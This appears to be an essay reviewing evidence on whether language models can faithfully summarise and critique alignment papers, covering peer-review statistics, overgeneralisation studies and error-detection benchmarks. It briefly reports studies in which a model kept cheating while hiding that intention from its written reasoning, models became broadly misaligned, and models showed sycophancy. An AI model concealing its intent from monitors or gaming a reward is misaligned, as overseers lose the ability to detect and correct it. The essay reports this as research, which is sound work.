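# Can language models be trusted to read and critique alignment research?

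## What is being asked of the model, and how good are human readers?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Its results appear in conference papers, web forum posts, and reports that AI companies publish alongside new models. Some of these results inform high-stakes decisions, such as whether a company can safely release a system, so it matters that someone competent has checked them for mistakes.

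That reader is now sometimes a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Several plans for making more advanced AI safe would give these models much of the reading and criticism. Whether they would do it well depends on the specific reading task and on how they compare with human reviewers, who perform worse than most people expect.

### What alignment researchers produce

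In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. Some of the work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tests. Researchers measure it, change the training, and measure again.

Much other alignment research resembles ordinary laboratory science, with AI models as the subjects. Among Carlsmith's examples, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure computer code and found that they became misaligned more generally. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat, and found that it kept cheating but stopped showing the intention. A sceptical reader of such a paper can ask whether another explanation fits the data, and can often run a further experiment to find out.

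Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) tried to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which roughly means assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematical work like this is easier to check in one respect, because a competent reader can verify that a theorem follows from the definitions. It is harder to check whether the definitions capture what matters for AI, because no proof can settle that, so Carlsmith classes such work as conceptual research.

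Conceptual research is work that people have to judge by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or proof is available when they need to judge it. Carlsmith's examples include an analysis by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) of the risk that training produces a system with its own goals, and a proposal by Irving and colleagues (2018) to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating empirical science but a weak record with conceptual research, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and futurism suggest.

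Safety reports draw on all of this. A developer's system card describes a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. An overall safety assessment combines the evidence into an estimate of how likely the system is to be safe. The test results may be solid even if the inference from them to the estimate is debatable.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it does not and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is also fuzzy, because nobody can write down the exact rule, but people do it very well. The worrying cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which Bowkis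 and colleagues call hard to supervise. They expect alignment to have many such tasks, because researchers cannot release a dangerous system and watch what happens, and must instead measure something else and argue that it is relevant.

### More papers than readers

Estimates of how much alignment research exists depend heavily on how the field is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, uses a broad definition on its *AI safety* page. By that definition, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024. ETO puts that at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Most alignment researchers would not recognise the bulk of these as part of their field.

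Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field, gives a narrower count. It lists about 800 papers, posts and other links for the year to November 2025, up from about 300 the year before and 200 the year before that. Part of the rise comes from a more thorough search, according to the review's *Methodology* page. On the same page, the reviewers estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year and predict that the list will eventually be impractical to compile by hand, even with help from language models. Someone reading one item every working day would cover about a third of the list in a year. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and warned that the result was "still too long to read".

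The supply of careful readers is also uneven. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), which announced a new journal for the field, described reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and peer review in alignment as particularly fragmented. Machine-learning conferences serve some kinds of work well enough, but conceptual and theoretical papers often have no suitable pool of reviewers. This matters because experiments will not correct the errors in these papers. The Alignment Journal has since begun inviting selected manuscripts and plans to open submissions in October 2026.

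AI is also adding to the amount of research that needs review. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of AI agents (language models that use tools and work through long tasks in a loop) tackle problems in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so they could not simply ignore the rest. Agents have started to produce alignment research too. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in August 2026 that agents working as automated researchers had found training methods that reduce failures such as deception, and that these methods beat ideas from experienced researchers.

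Some people already use language models to read the research for them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) describes one such project by a former quantitative trader new to the field. Corm started from about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out, summarise and tag the relevant ones, producing a database of close to 4,000. Corm finds it helpful for locating papers and data sets at the start of a project. Claude also scored each paper for novelty and applicability, but Corm advises readers not to rely much on those scores.

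### Four reading jobs

Corm's split verdict is reasonable because "reading a paper" covers several tasks, and a model could be good at one and poor at another.

**Summarising a paper.** A summary can be trusted if it is faithful, meaning that it makes only claims the paper supports and keeps the limits the paper states. It can fail by including a hallucinated claim, which nothing in the paper supports, or by overgeneralising, for instance by turning "this happened in two small models" into "this happens in language models".

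Fabrications of this kind have already appeared in the alignment literature. After Arb Research posted its review, a commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work it covered, pointed out that the three papers listed for AE Studio had working links but titles that matched no real publication. The critique listed beside them did not exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. These errors got through even though Arb Research had used language models only for simple, closely watched steps.

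**Finding a paper's flaws.** A critique is a specific objection to a claim, method or argument, and how far a critic can be trusted depends on its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the paper's real flaws that the critic finds. Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are correct. Suppose a paper has 5 flaws and a model makes 10 objections, of which 3 are correct and each names a different flaw. Its recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and its precision is 3 out of 10, or 30%.

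Neither precision nor recall means much without the other. A model that objects to every sentence will have excellent recall but be useless, because a person must then sort through the objections. Precision can be perfect when a model makes only one safe objection per paper, even though it misses nearly everything else. Recall is also hard to measure on real papers because nobody knows all their flaws, so experimenters often plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewer catches.

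**Judging other people's objections.** An editor who receives a hostile review and the author's rebuttal has to decide who is right. A model trusted with this job would need to uphold sound objections and dismiss unsound ones, however confidently either side wrote. This may be easier than reviewing. Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025), discussed in the Alignment Journal's April 2026 post on its plans for AI tools, rank four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, auditing someone else's review, and arbitrating a dispute in which both sides have set out their case. The ranking is plausible, though the supporting experiments concerned a single rejected conference paper.

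**Weighing a body of work.** Somebody has to judge what forty papers, or forty safety tests, show together. Trust here means calibration, so about 95% of the systems that the reader calls 95% likely to be safe should be safe. Getting each paper right is not enough, because the papers may share a mistake. Suppose each of five tests misses a dangerous system 20% of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if they fail independently, but one time in five if they rest on the same wrong assumption and fail together. Bowkis and colleagues regard handling such correlated errors as a hard-to-supervise task in its own right, and warn that an assessment can go badly wrong even when no single piece of evidence is mistaken.

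Sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise or agree with a person against the evidence, can undermine any of these tasks. For example, a sycophantic reviewer is more lenient when the paper's author asks for the review.

### How many flaws do human reviewers find?

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The experimenters inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of 29% to 33%.

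Reviewers varied widely. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, the number of errors they found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9, so finding either one error or four was fairly ordinary.

Some of the shortfall is probably due to reviewers stopping once they had seen enough to reject the paper. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. The most frequently caught error was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the rejecting reviewers spotted it, against fewer than 40% of the others.

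Training helps reviewers a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) pools ten randomised trials, but only one, with 418 reviewers, measured error detection. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, though Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty. The gain may not last. In the *BMJ* trial it was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a scientific-publishing non-profit.

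Comparing a model's score with these figures requires some care. The figures measure recall, so they don't show how many of the reviewers' other objections were wrong. They also come from clinical research, where everybody agrees that randomisation should be fair, so a planted violation is a fairly clear-cut error. Alignment research has few settled methodological conventions, as the Alignment Journal's editors point out. I don't know how much that lowers recall, but I doubt it would raise it.

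### How often do reviewers agree?

Measuring recall requires a list of known flaws. Without one, researchers often measure whether two reviewers of the same manuscript agree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found weak agreement on both of the usual measures.

The intraclass correlation, which applies to ratings on a scale, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between manuscripts rather than between reviewers. It is 1 when reviewers of the same manuscript always give it the same rating, and 0 when one reviewer's rating doesn't help predict another's. The average was 0.34, so about a third of the variation reflected the manuscripts and two thirds reflected disagreement between reviewers.

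Cohen's kappa applies to verdicts such as "accept" and "reject", and corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each rejected half of the manuscripts they saw, they would agree on 50 in 100 by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 would raise that to between 58 and 59.

Even these averages may overstate agreement. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies reported lower agreement, and the intraclass correlation fell to 0.23 in an analysis that gave those studies more weight.

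Reviewers' objections can be correct even when the reviewers agree weakly. Two people who each find three of nine real errors at random will, on average, have only one in common. Low recall alone therefore produces a good deal of disagreement. A model hasn't failed just because its review differs from a particular expert's, since a second expert's review would probably have differed too.

Alignment experts disagree about the value of whole kinds of research, as well as about individual papers. Carlsmith reports that some people consider conceptual work basically the only kind that matters and others consider it basically irrelevant, so "as good as a top expert" has no agreed meaning.

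Journals cope with unreliable reviewers by using several. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.34 and the reviewers err independently, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives about 0.61 for the mean of three. The gain is smaller when reviewers tend to make the same errors. Three copies of one language model share their training and are likely to share blind spots, so adding copies may help much less than adding people.

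## Do summaries by language models say what the paper says?

Suppose researchers build a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to tell the model's deceptive answers from its honest ones. They test it on four small models instructed to lie. The probe catches the lies in three of the models but misses them in the largest. A colleague asks a chatbot to summarize the paper and gets "probes detect deception", which leaves out the failure and the fact that the models were small and had been told to lie.

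Every word of that summary has some basis in the invented paper, but the summary changes the paper's meaning in at least five places. Each change could lead someone to a bad decision.

| In the paper | In the summary | A decision it could distort |
|---|---|---|
| One probe design | "Probes" | A team picks a cheaper design that nobody has tested |
| "Detected", in one experiment | "Detect" | A company skips repeating the test on its own model |
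| Three models out of four | No number | An assessor takes a clean result as near-proof that a model is honest |
| Small test models | No mention | A company relies on the probe to monitor a far larger model |
| Lies the researchers asked for | "Deception" | A reviewer assumes the probe would also catch lies that nobody asked for |

All five are cases of widened scope, or overgeneralisation. A summary of the same paper could fail in other ways:

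- **Invention.** It could include a hallucinated claim, for instance that the probe beat human reviewers.
- **Wrong numbers.** It could report success in all four models.
- **Dropped limits.** It could give the result correctly but leave out the warning that the researchers had told the models to lie.
- **Omission.** It could be accurate in every sentence and never mention the failure in the largest model, which is probably the result that matters most to a company with a larger one.

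A reader can catch an invented claim or a wrong number in a summary by checking it against the paper. Omissions are harder to catch because the summary contains no sentence to check.

### The 2025 test of overgeneralisation

The main evidence on widened scope comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, for which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of full medical articles.

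Two researchers coded every original and every summary for three markers of a generalised conclusion. The first was generic wording, which makes a claim about a whole category without a quantity, as in "statins reduce heart attacks". The second was the present tense, as when "was effective in this study" becomes "is effective". The third was advice to act, as when a summary recommends a treatment but the original only described its effects. Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralisation if a summary had a marker and its original had none. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from and agreed well with the first two (a kappa of 0.79 or higher).

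One of the originals reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. Two dose levels, taken weekly, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first after a plain request and then after a request with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that combination.

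| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Models differed greatly. Claude 2 did not broaden conclusions overall, while LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened those of 71 of the 80 cautious abstracts. Models narrowed conclusions far less often than they broadened them. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened 48 and narrowed 3.

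Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised. The recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet only ChatGPT's result was statistically significant. Both counts were roughly double the count for the original abstracts.

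They also concluded that newer models tended to do worse, though ten models are weak evidence for a trend. In the table, this holds for LLaMA and Claude, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o.

Surprisingly, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the one exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy might bring it about, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Another possibility is that the models treated accuracy as getting facts right rather than keeping claims narrow. Nobody has tested either explanation. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

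Peters and Chin-Yee then compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for doctors. The experts broadened conclusions no more than chance would explain. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. (Odds grow faster than counts. An increase from 20 in 100 to 50 in 100 quadruples the odds.) The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and did not include Claude.

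### Is the abstract a fair yardstick?

Grawitch, in the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this method penalises summaries for interpreting the paper, which readers expect them to do to some extent. An abstract is one of the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, and authors routinely generalise much further in the discussion section. Counting changes of wording cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted.

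Grawitch is right about some of the cases. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not" significantly increase it. This counts as an overgeneralisation, as the dulaglutide summary does, but it would mislead far fewer people. The percentages therefore measure how often the wording became broader, not how often a reader would be misled. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press article about the study, itself overgeneralised by reporting "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

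But wording does affect what readers believe. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two models to rate how widely one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine apply. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones on a five-point scale. The effect is modest, but it comes from changing only a few words. Readers also found the past-tense versions slightly more credible.

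For alignment research, the strict standard is also closer to what readers need. Someone deciding whether to rely on a probe has to know which models the team tested, and can then judge how far the result generalises. Grawitch regards *Journal Watch* as a narrow genre, written by experts for clinicians, but alignment needs much the same kind of summary, written by experts for professionals who must act on the results.

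A more serious worry is that abstracts may be too lenient a standard for judging summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee found a generalised conclusion in 108 of their 200 abstracts, and only 20 of those came from medical journals. So 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals were already generalised before any model summarised them. If alignment abstracts are similar, a model's summary can match the abstract and still repeat its overstatement. Catching that means comparing the summary with the full paper, where authors usually state the limits of their findings.

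### Newer models, one paper at a time

No one seems to have repeated the 2025 test on newer models, and the closest evidence is limited. In an informal check on a single article, Grawitch tried the three original prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. Peters and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 which of four wordings would best report a medical finding. It chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly preferred "this study suggests", as people did. Choosing a wording is easier than writing a summary, but the result suggests that at least one newer model still tends to overgeneralize.

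Researchers have done more work on whether newer models invent things. Strong models seem to do so fairly rarely when summarising a single paper. For *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of scientific papers with summaries at several lengths, two machine-learning researchers checked 223 model-written statements of what 50 papers contributed. They judged 91.7% fully supported, 8.3% partly supported and none unsupported. Statements that widen a paper's scope would probably be among the partly supported ones. At a rate of 8.3%, a summary with ten statements about a paper's contributions would contain almost one partly supported statement on average.

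*Sci-Surf* (2026) tested longer, blog-style digests of 1,000 papers. Digests by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, averaged 0.22 critical errors, or about one for every four or five digests. Two open Qwen models averaged more than two per digest. Gemini made about twice as many critical errors when it received a PDF instead of cleanly structured text.

*Sci-Surf* used a DeepSeek model to count errors, and the model agreed only moderately with human checkers (a kappa of 0.45). Its count could easily miss overgeneralisation. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs, leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported. A model that leaves out caveats when writing a summary may also miss their absence when checking one.

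*Faithful by Design* (2026) is less encouraging. One annotator scored 51 clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six kinds of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55, and the three models had similar patterns of scores. The task may explain part of the difference from *SciZoom*, because these summaries were for several audiences, and a model explaining a trial to non-specialists will tend to add background that is not in the trial record.

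Whether people or models write more faithful summaries can depend on how one treats added background. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on five collections of texts. Crowd workers rated the human summaries as more faithful and more informative, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. Only one collection consisted of written reports on scientific papers. On that collection, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims against the source alone, which is the strict definition of faithfulness. The human scores recovered when the researchers also checked outside knowledge, because the human writers had added context that was true but absent from the paper.

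The 2025 result is still a warning that models can broaden a claim without inventing anything. They differ greatly in how often they do this. The percentages are for models available by March 2025 and should not be quoted for current ones, which could be better or worse. None of these tests used alignment papers, although the *SciZoom* check comes fairly close.

If someone asks a model to tidy up a summary, the new version may lose caveats that the first draft kept. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models carefully hedged paragraphs with the underlying data and asked them to make the text more compelling for a top journal. The models strengthened the claims in all 45 cases. Explicit rules about staying within the evidence reduced the rate to between 60% and 63%. However, one of the models was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the task was polishing rather than summarising.

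### Many papers at once

Hundreds of alignment papers appear each year, so a reader will often want a single summary of forty papers instead of one for each. "Deep research" systems offer this by having several AI agents search for sources and take notes, which another agent uses to write a report with citations.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined the agents inside three open-source systems one by one, checking whether each sampled sentence was supported by the agent's own inputs and kept the right citations. In MS-Agent, the agent that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences. The corresponding agent in Nvidia's AI-Q, which merged all the documents from a search, made mistakes in 62%.

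Those two systems use different models, so merging may not explain the whole gap. TrajectoryKit, the third system, gives a cleaner comparison because it runs the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage. It made mistakes in 15% of sentences when summarising single documents, 50% when writing research notes and 92.5% when assembling the final report. A manual check of its reports found precise statistics attributed to sources that did not contain them.

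Many statements in the finished reports lacked adequate citations. Citations supported 58.7% of the statements that needed one in AI-Q's reports, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. In many of the failures, the agent's inputs supported the claim but the citation was missing or incomplete. However, about 31% of the failures in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. In a larger sample, telling AI-Q's report-writing agent not to use uncited information raised the share of supported statements by about five percentage points.

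Commercial models have a similar problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports from web searches. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the other commercial models fell in between. A link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true.

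Raising the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is unfortunate because a model that has consulted more sources looks more thorough.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the source was never meant to support. The model that scored the claims also counted uncertain cases as failures.

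Both studies used general web topics. Results look better on scientific literature, but they depend heavily on the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested four open models using the methods of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems built to answer questions from research papers. They ran five automated checkers on the same answers. About 3% of citations counted as unsupported under the most lenient checker, and up to 18% under the strictest.

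Much of that difference came from false alarms. On a separate set of claims that people had labelled, the strictest checker accepted only a quarter of the supported ones. When one checker flagged a citation, another usually accepted it. Goo and colleagues conclude that rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same checker and procedure. The same caution applies to comparing their own figures with the much worse ones for web reports, especially since they supplied the source passages themselves, which removed any errors from searching.

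Checking citations also doesn't catch bad sources or missing ones. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists commented that the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated errors from poor ones. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a draft that seemed competent at first but had left out eleven of the assigned papers. A review of forty papers on probes could pass every citation check and still mislead its reader if it left out the papers in which the probes failed.

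## Do models find the flaws in technical papers?

In spring 2025, the best language model in one test found about a fifth of the errors that authors had admitted in their own papers. By November 2026, the best model in another test found about four-fifths of the errors that researchers had planted in machine-learning papers. The tests differ, so the rise doesn't measure how much models improved.

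Both tests also consist mostly of errors that a careful reader can confirm from the paper alone, such as a wrong equation or a number that differs between the text and a table. Some of the most important flaws in alignment research can't be confirmed this way.

### Admitted errors and planted errors

To measure recall, experimenters can plant errors in papers or use papers whose authors have admitted an error by withdrawing the paper, correcting it or conceding the point to a critic.

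Admitted errors are real mistakes that their authors missed. However, they are scarce and a skewed sample, because somebody had to notice each error and the authors had to accept it. Authors can hardly deny a broken proof or a duplicated image, but they are much less likely to withdraw a paper because its experiment was a poor test of its claim. The papers may also contain unlisted errors, so a model's correct objection can be counted as a false alarm.

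Planting errors in papers avoids the scarcity of known real errors, and the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong and where. However, planted errors are less realistic. A language model usually writes them, and other language models may notice them easily. The experimenter also controls the difficulty, so a recall of 40% or 80% means little unless we know how the errors were chosen.

### Tests on admitted errors

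Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It uses 83 papers from ten fields, containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The researchers gave ten models the text and figures of each paper and asked them to identify every error and its location. A model got credit if it gave the right location and another model judged that its description matched the known error.

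The best performer was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its recall was 21.1% and its precision 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 10.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 6%.

o3's results varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts at each paper, it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated or manipulated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of the image errors.

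Son and colleagues counted every unlisted objection as wrong, which could make the precision figure too low, so they asked specialists to read the objections o3 and Gemini made to a few of the papers. Only one unlisted objection was right, and it concerned a unit of measurement. In a mathematics paper, both models objected only to the one section that the real error did not affect. In a materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one described the acid before mixing and the other described the final mixture.

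The same version of o3 did far better in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025). The test used 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv, and allowed each model up to five objections per paper. o3 named the error the authors had admitted in 48% of the papers when it read PDFs, and in 51% when it read the source files. Gemini 2.5 Pro named it in 39% when it read PDFs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named it in 11%, largely because it reported no problem in 65% of the papers.

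o3's results on SPOT imply that it raised three or four objections per paper, so the number of guesses doesn't explain the gap between 21% and about 50%. The choice of papers probably explains some of it. About four fifths of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics or physics, where o3 does better. When Son and colleagues counted only the 48 SPOT errors that a reader could detect without figures, o3's recall rose to 35%.

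A model's measured score also depends on which model judges its objections. Zhang and Abernethy had two models judge whether an objection matched the authors' withdrawal note, and required both to agree. On PDFs, the same objections from o3 would have scored 50% with o3 as the only judge and 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge. Gemini accepted matches too readily. In one case, the withdrawal note mentioned an error in equation 13 and the objection concerned an unnumbered equation, but Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that they were the same.

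### Tests on planted errors

For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, one per altered copy. They had a model list each paper's main claims, then rewrite passages to introduce a conceptual mistake that undermined one of those claims. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 118 of the errors and judged 110 valid.

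To make the test hard, the researchers gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that wrote the error, and discarded the error if the copy found it. This and other screening left only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 39% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each of five models could then highlight up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, highlighting a passage that contained the error in 39.1% of cases. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 35.2%, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in between 20% and 23%. When only the first choice counted, GPT-5's score fell to 9.0%. Even that score is somewhat generous, because a model could get credit for highlighting the right passage without explaining what was wrong with it.

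Models seem to miss errors partly by chance. GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had planted itself, although a copy of GPT-5 had already looked for all of them and found none. A second look clearly helps, even though the scoring was a little more lenient the second time.

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) planted more than ten errors in each of 220 conference papers. Screening removed failed and implausible errors, but not easy ones. On a subset of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51% of the errors when it read each paper in one pass, and about 62% when it worked section by section with a shared record of the full paper.

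Models had more trouble with exaggeration than with contradiction. Tu and colleagues found that distorted claims and inflated rhetoric were among the hardest errors to detect, while faulty logic in the method and missing disclosures were easier. Errors in the abstract were harder to detect than errors elsewhere, which is awkward for anyone who relies on abstracts. These results fit the evidence that models overgeneralise when they write summaries.

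### Do reviews change when the reasoning is broken?

In all the tests so far, the model was told to look for errors. People often just ask for a review, however. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) investigated whether faulty reasoning in a paper affects the review a model writes.

The researchers started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. GPT-4o mini traced the reasoning from each paper's results to its conclusions and main findings, then broke one step. One altered paper claimed that a method beat "all existing models" when the original had compared it with only certain kinds of models. Another reported an extra 7% improvement that no experiment had produced. In a third, GPT-4o mini lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807, which weakened the conclusion based on it.

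The researchers also made harmless changes to each paper, such as switching to British spelling or moving the tables, and compared reviews of these versions with reviews of the broken ones. A system that noticed the broken reasoning should have discussed soundness more, praised the paper less and given lower scores when reviewing the broken versions. None of the dozen systems showed a significant difference on any of these measures.

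Faulty edits probably don't explain this result. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they checked did damage the paper's soundness. The measures also worked on artificial reviews to which the researchers had added a mention of the flaw and a lower score. But they might still have missed a real review that mentioned the flaw in one sentence and didn't change the score.

The larger limitation is that the study tested models including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but not o3 or GPT-5. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a system that fails this controlled test will also fail on real papers. That is reasonable for the systems they tested, but it doesn't extend to newer models or models asked specifically to find errors.

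In the same study, reviews of the original paper and of a harmlessly edited copy shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system. An author who fixes some spelling and asks for another review may therefore get a rather different list of objections.

### Results from 2026

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared complete reviewing systems as well as the models inside them. The most successful system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a lab in Chicago, not from OpenAI. It goes through a paper one passage at a time, checking each against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. It then merges duplicate comments.

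The researchers planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and machine learning, and ran the most expensive models on 24 of them. A comment counted as a detection if it quoted the altered text and a model judged that it identified the planted error. The table shows recall for GPT-5.5, first with a single prompt and then inside OpenAIReview.

| Type of planted error | Example | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
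|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Reversing cause and effect | 67% | 85% |
| Claim | A false statement about the results | 67% | 83% |
| Reasoning | A circular argument | 60% | 70% |
| Surface | A flipped sign in an equation | 46% | 47% |
| All | | 59.8% | 71.6% |

With Claude Opus 4.7, the system found 68.1% of the errors. Six models run separately through OpenAIReview found 83.3% between them, because some caught errors that others missed. Combining their comments would also give a person more false alarms to read.

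GPT-5.5 found false and exaggerated claims much more often here than altered equations, although such claims were hard to detect in *PaperAudit-Bench*. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without their reasoning mode, which may have hurt their performance on mathematics. The researchers also checked a sample of 40 planted errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. Those that weren't clearly valid were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims.

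The two other systems in the comparison did much worse. A commercial product called Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors, and the best version of an open-source program called coarse found 20.7%. Both produce only five to ten high-priority comments per paper, which partly explains why they found so few errors. An editor might still prefer a short review.

Nguyen and colleagues also studied OpenAIReview in ordinary use, running on Claude Opus 4.6. They analysed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers that the public had uploaded. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, a ratio of 1.44 to 1. That is mildly encouraging, but users voted on only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments they saw, and the quality of the rest is unknown.

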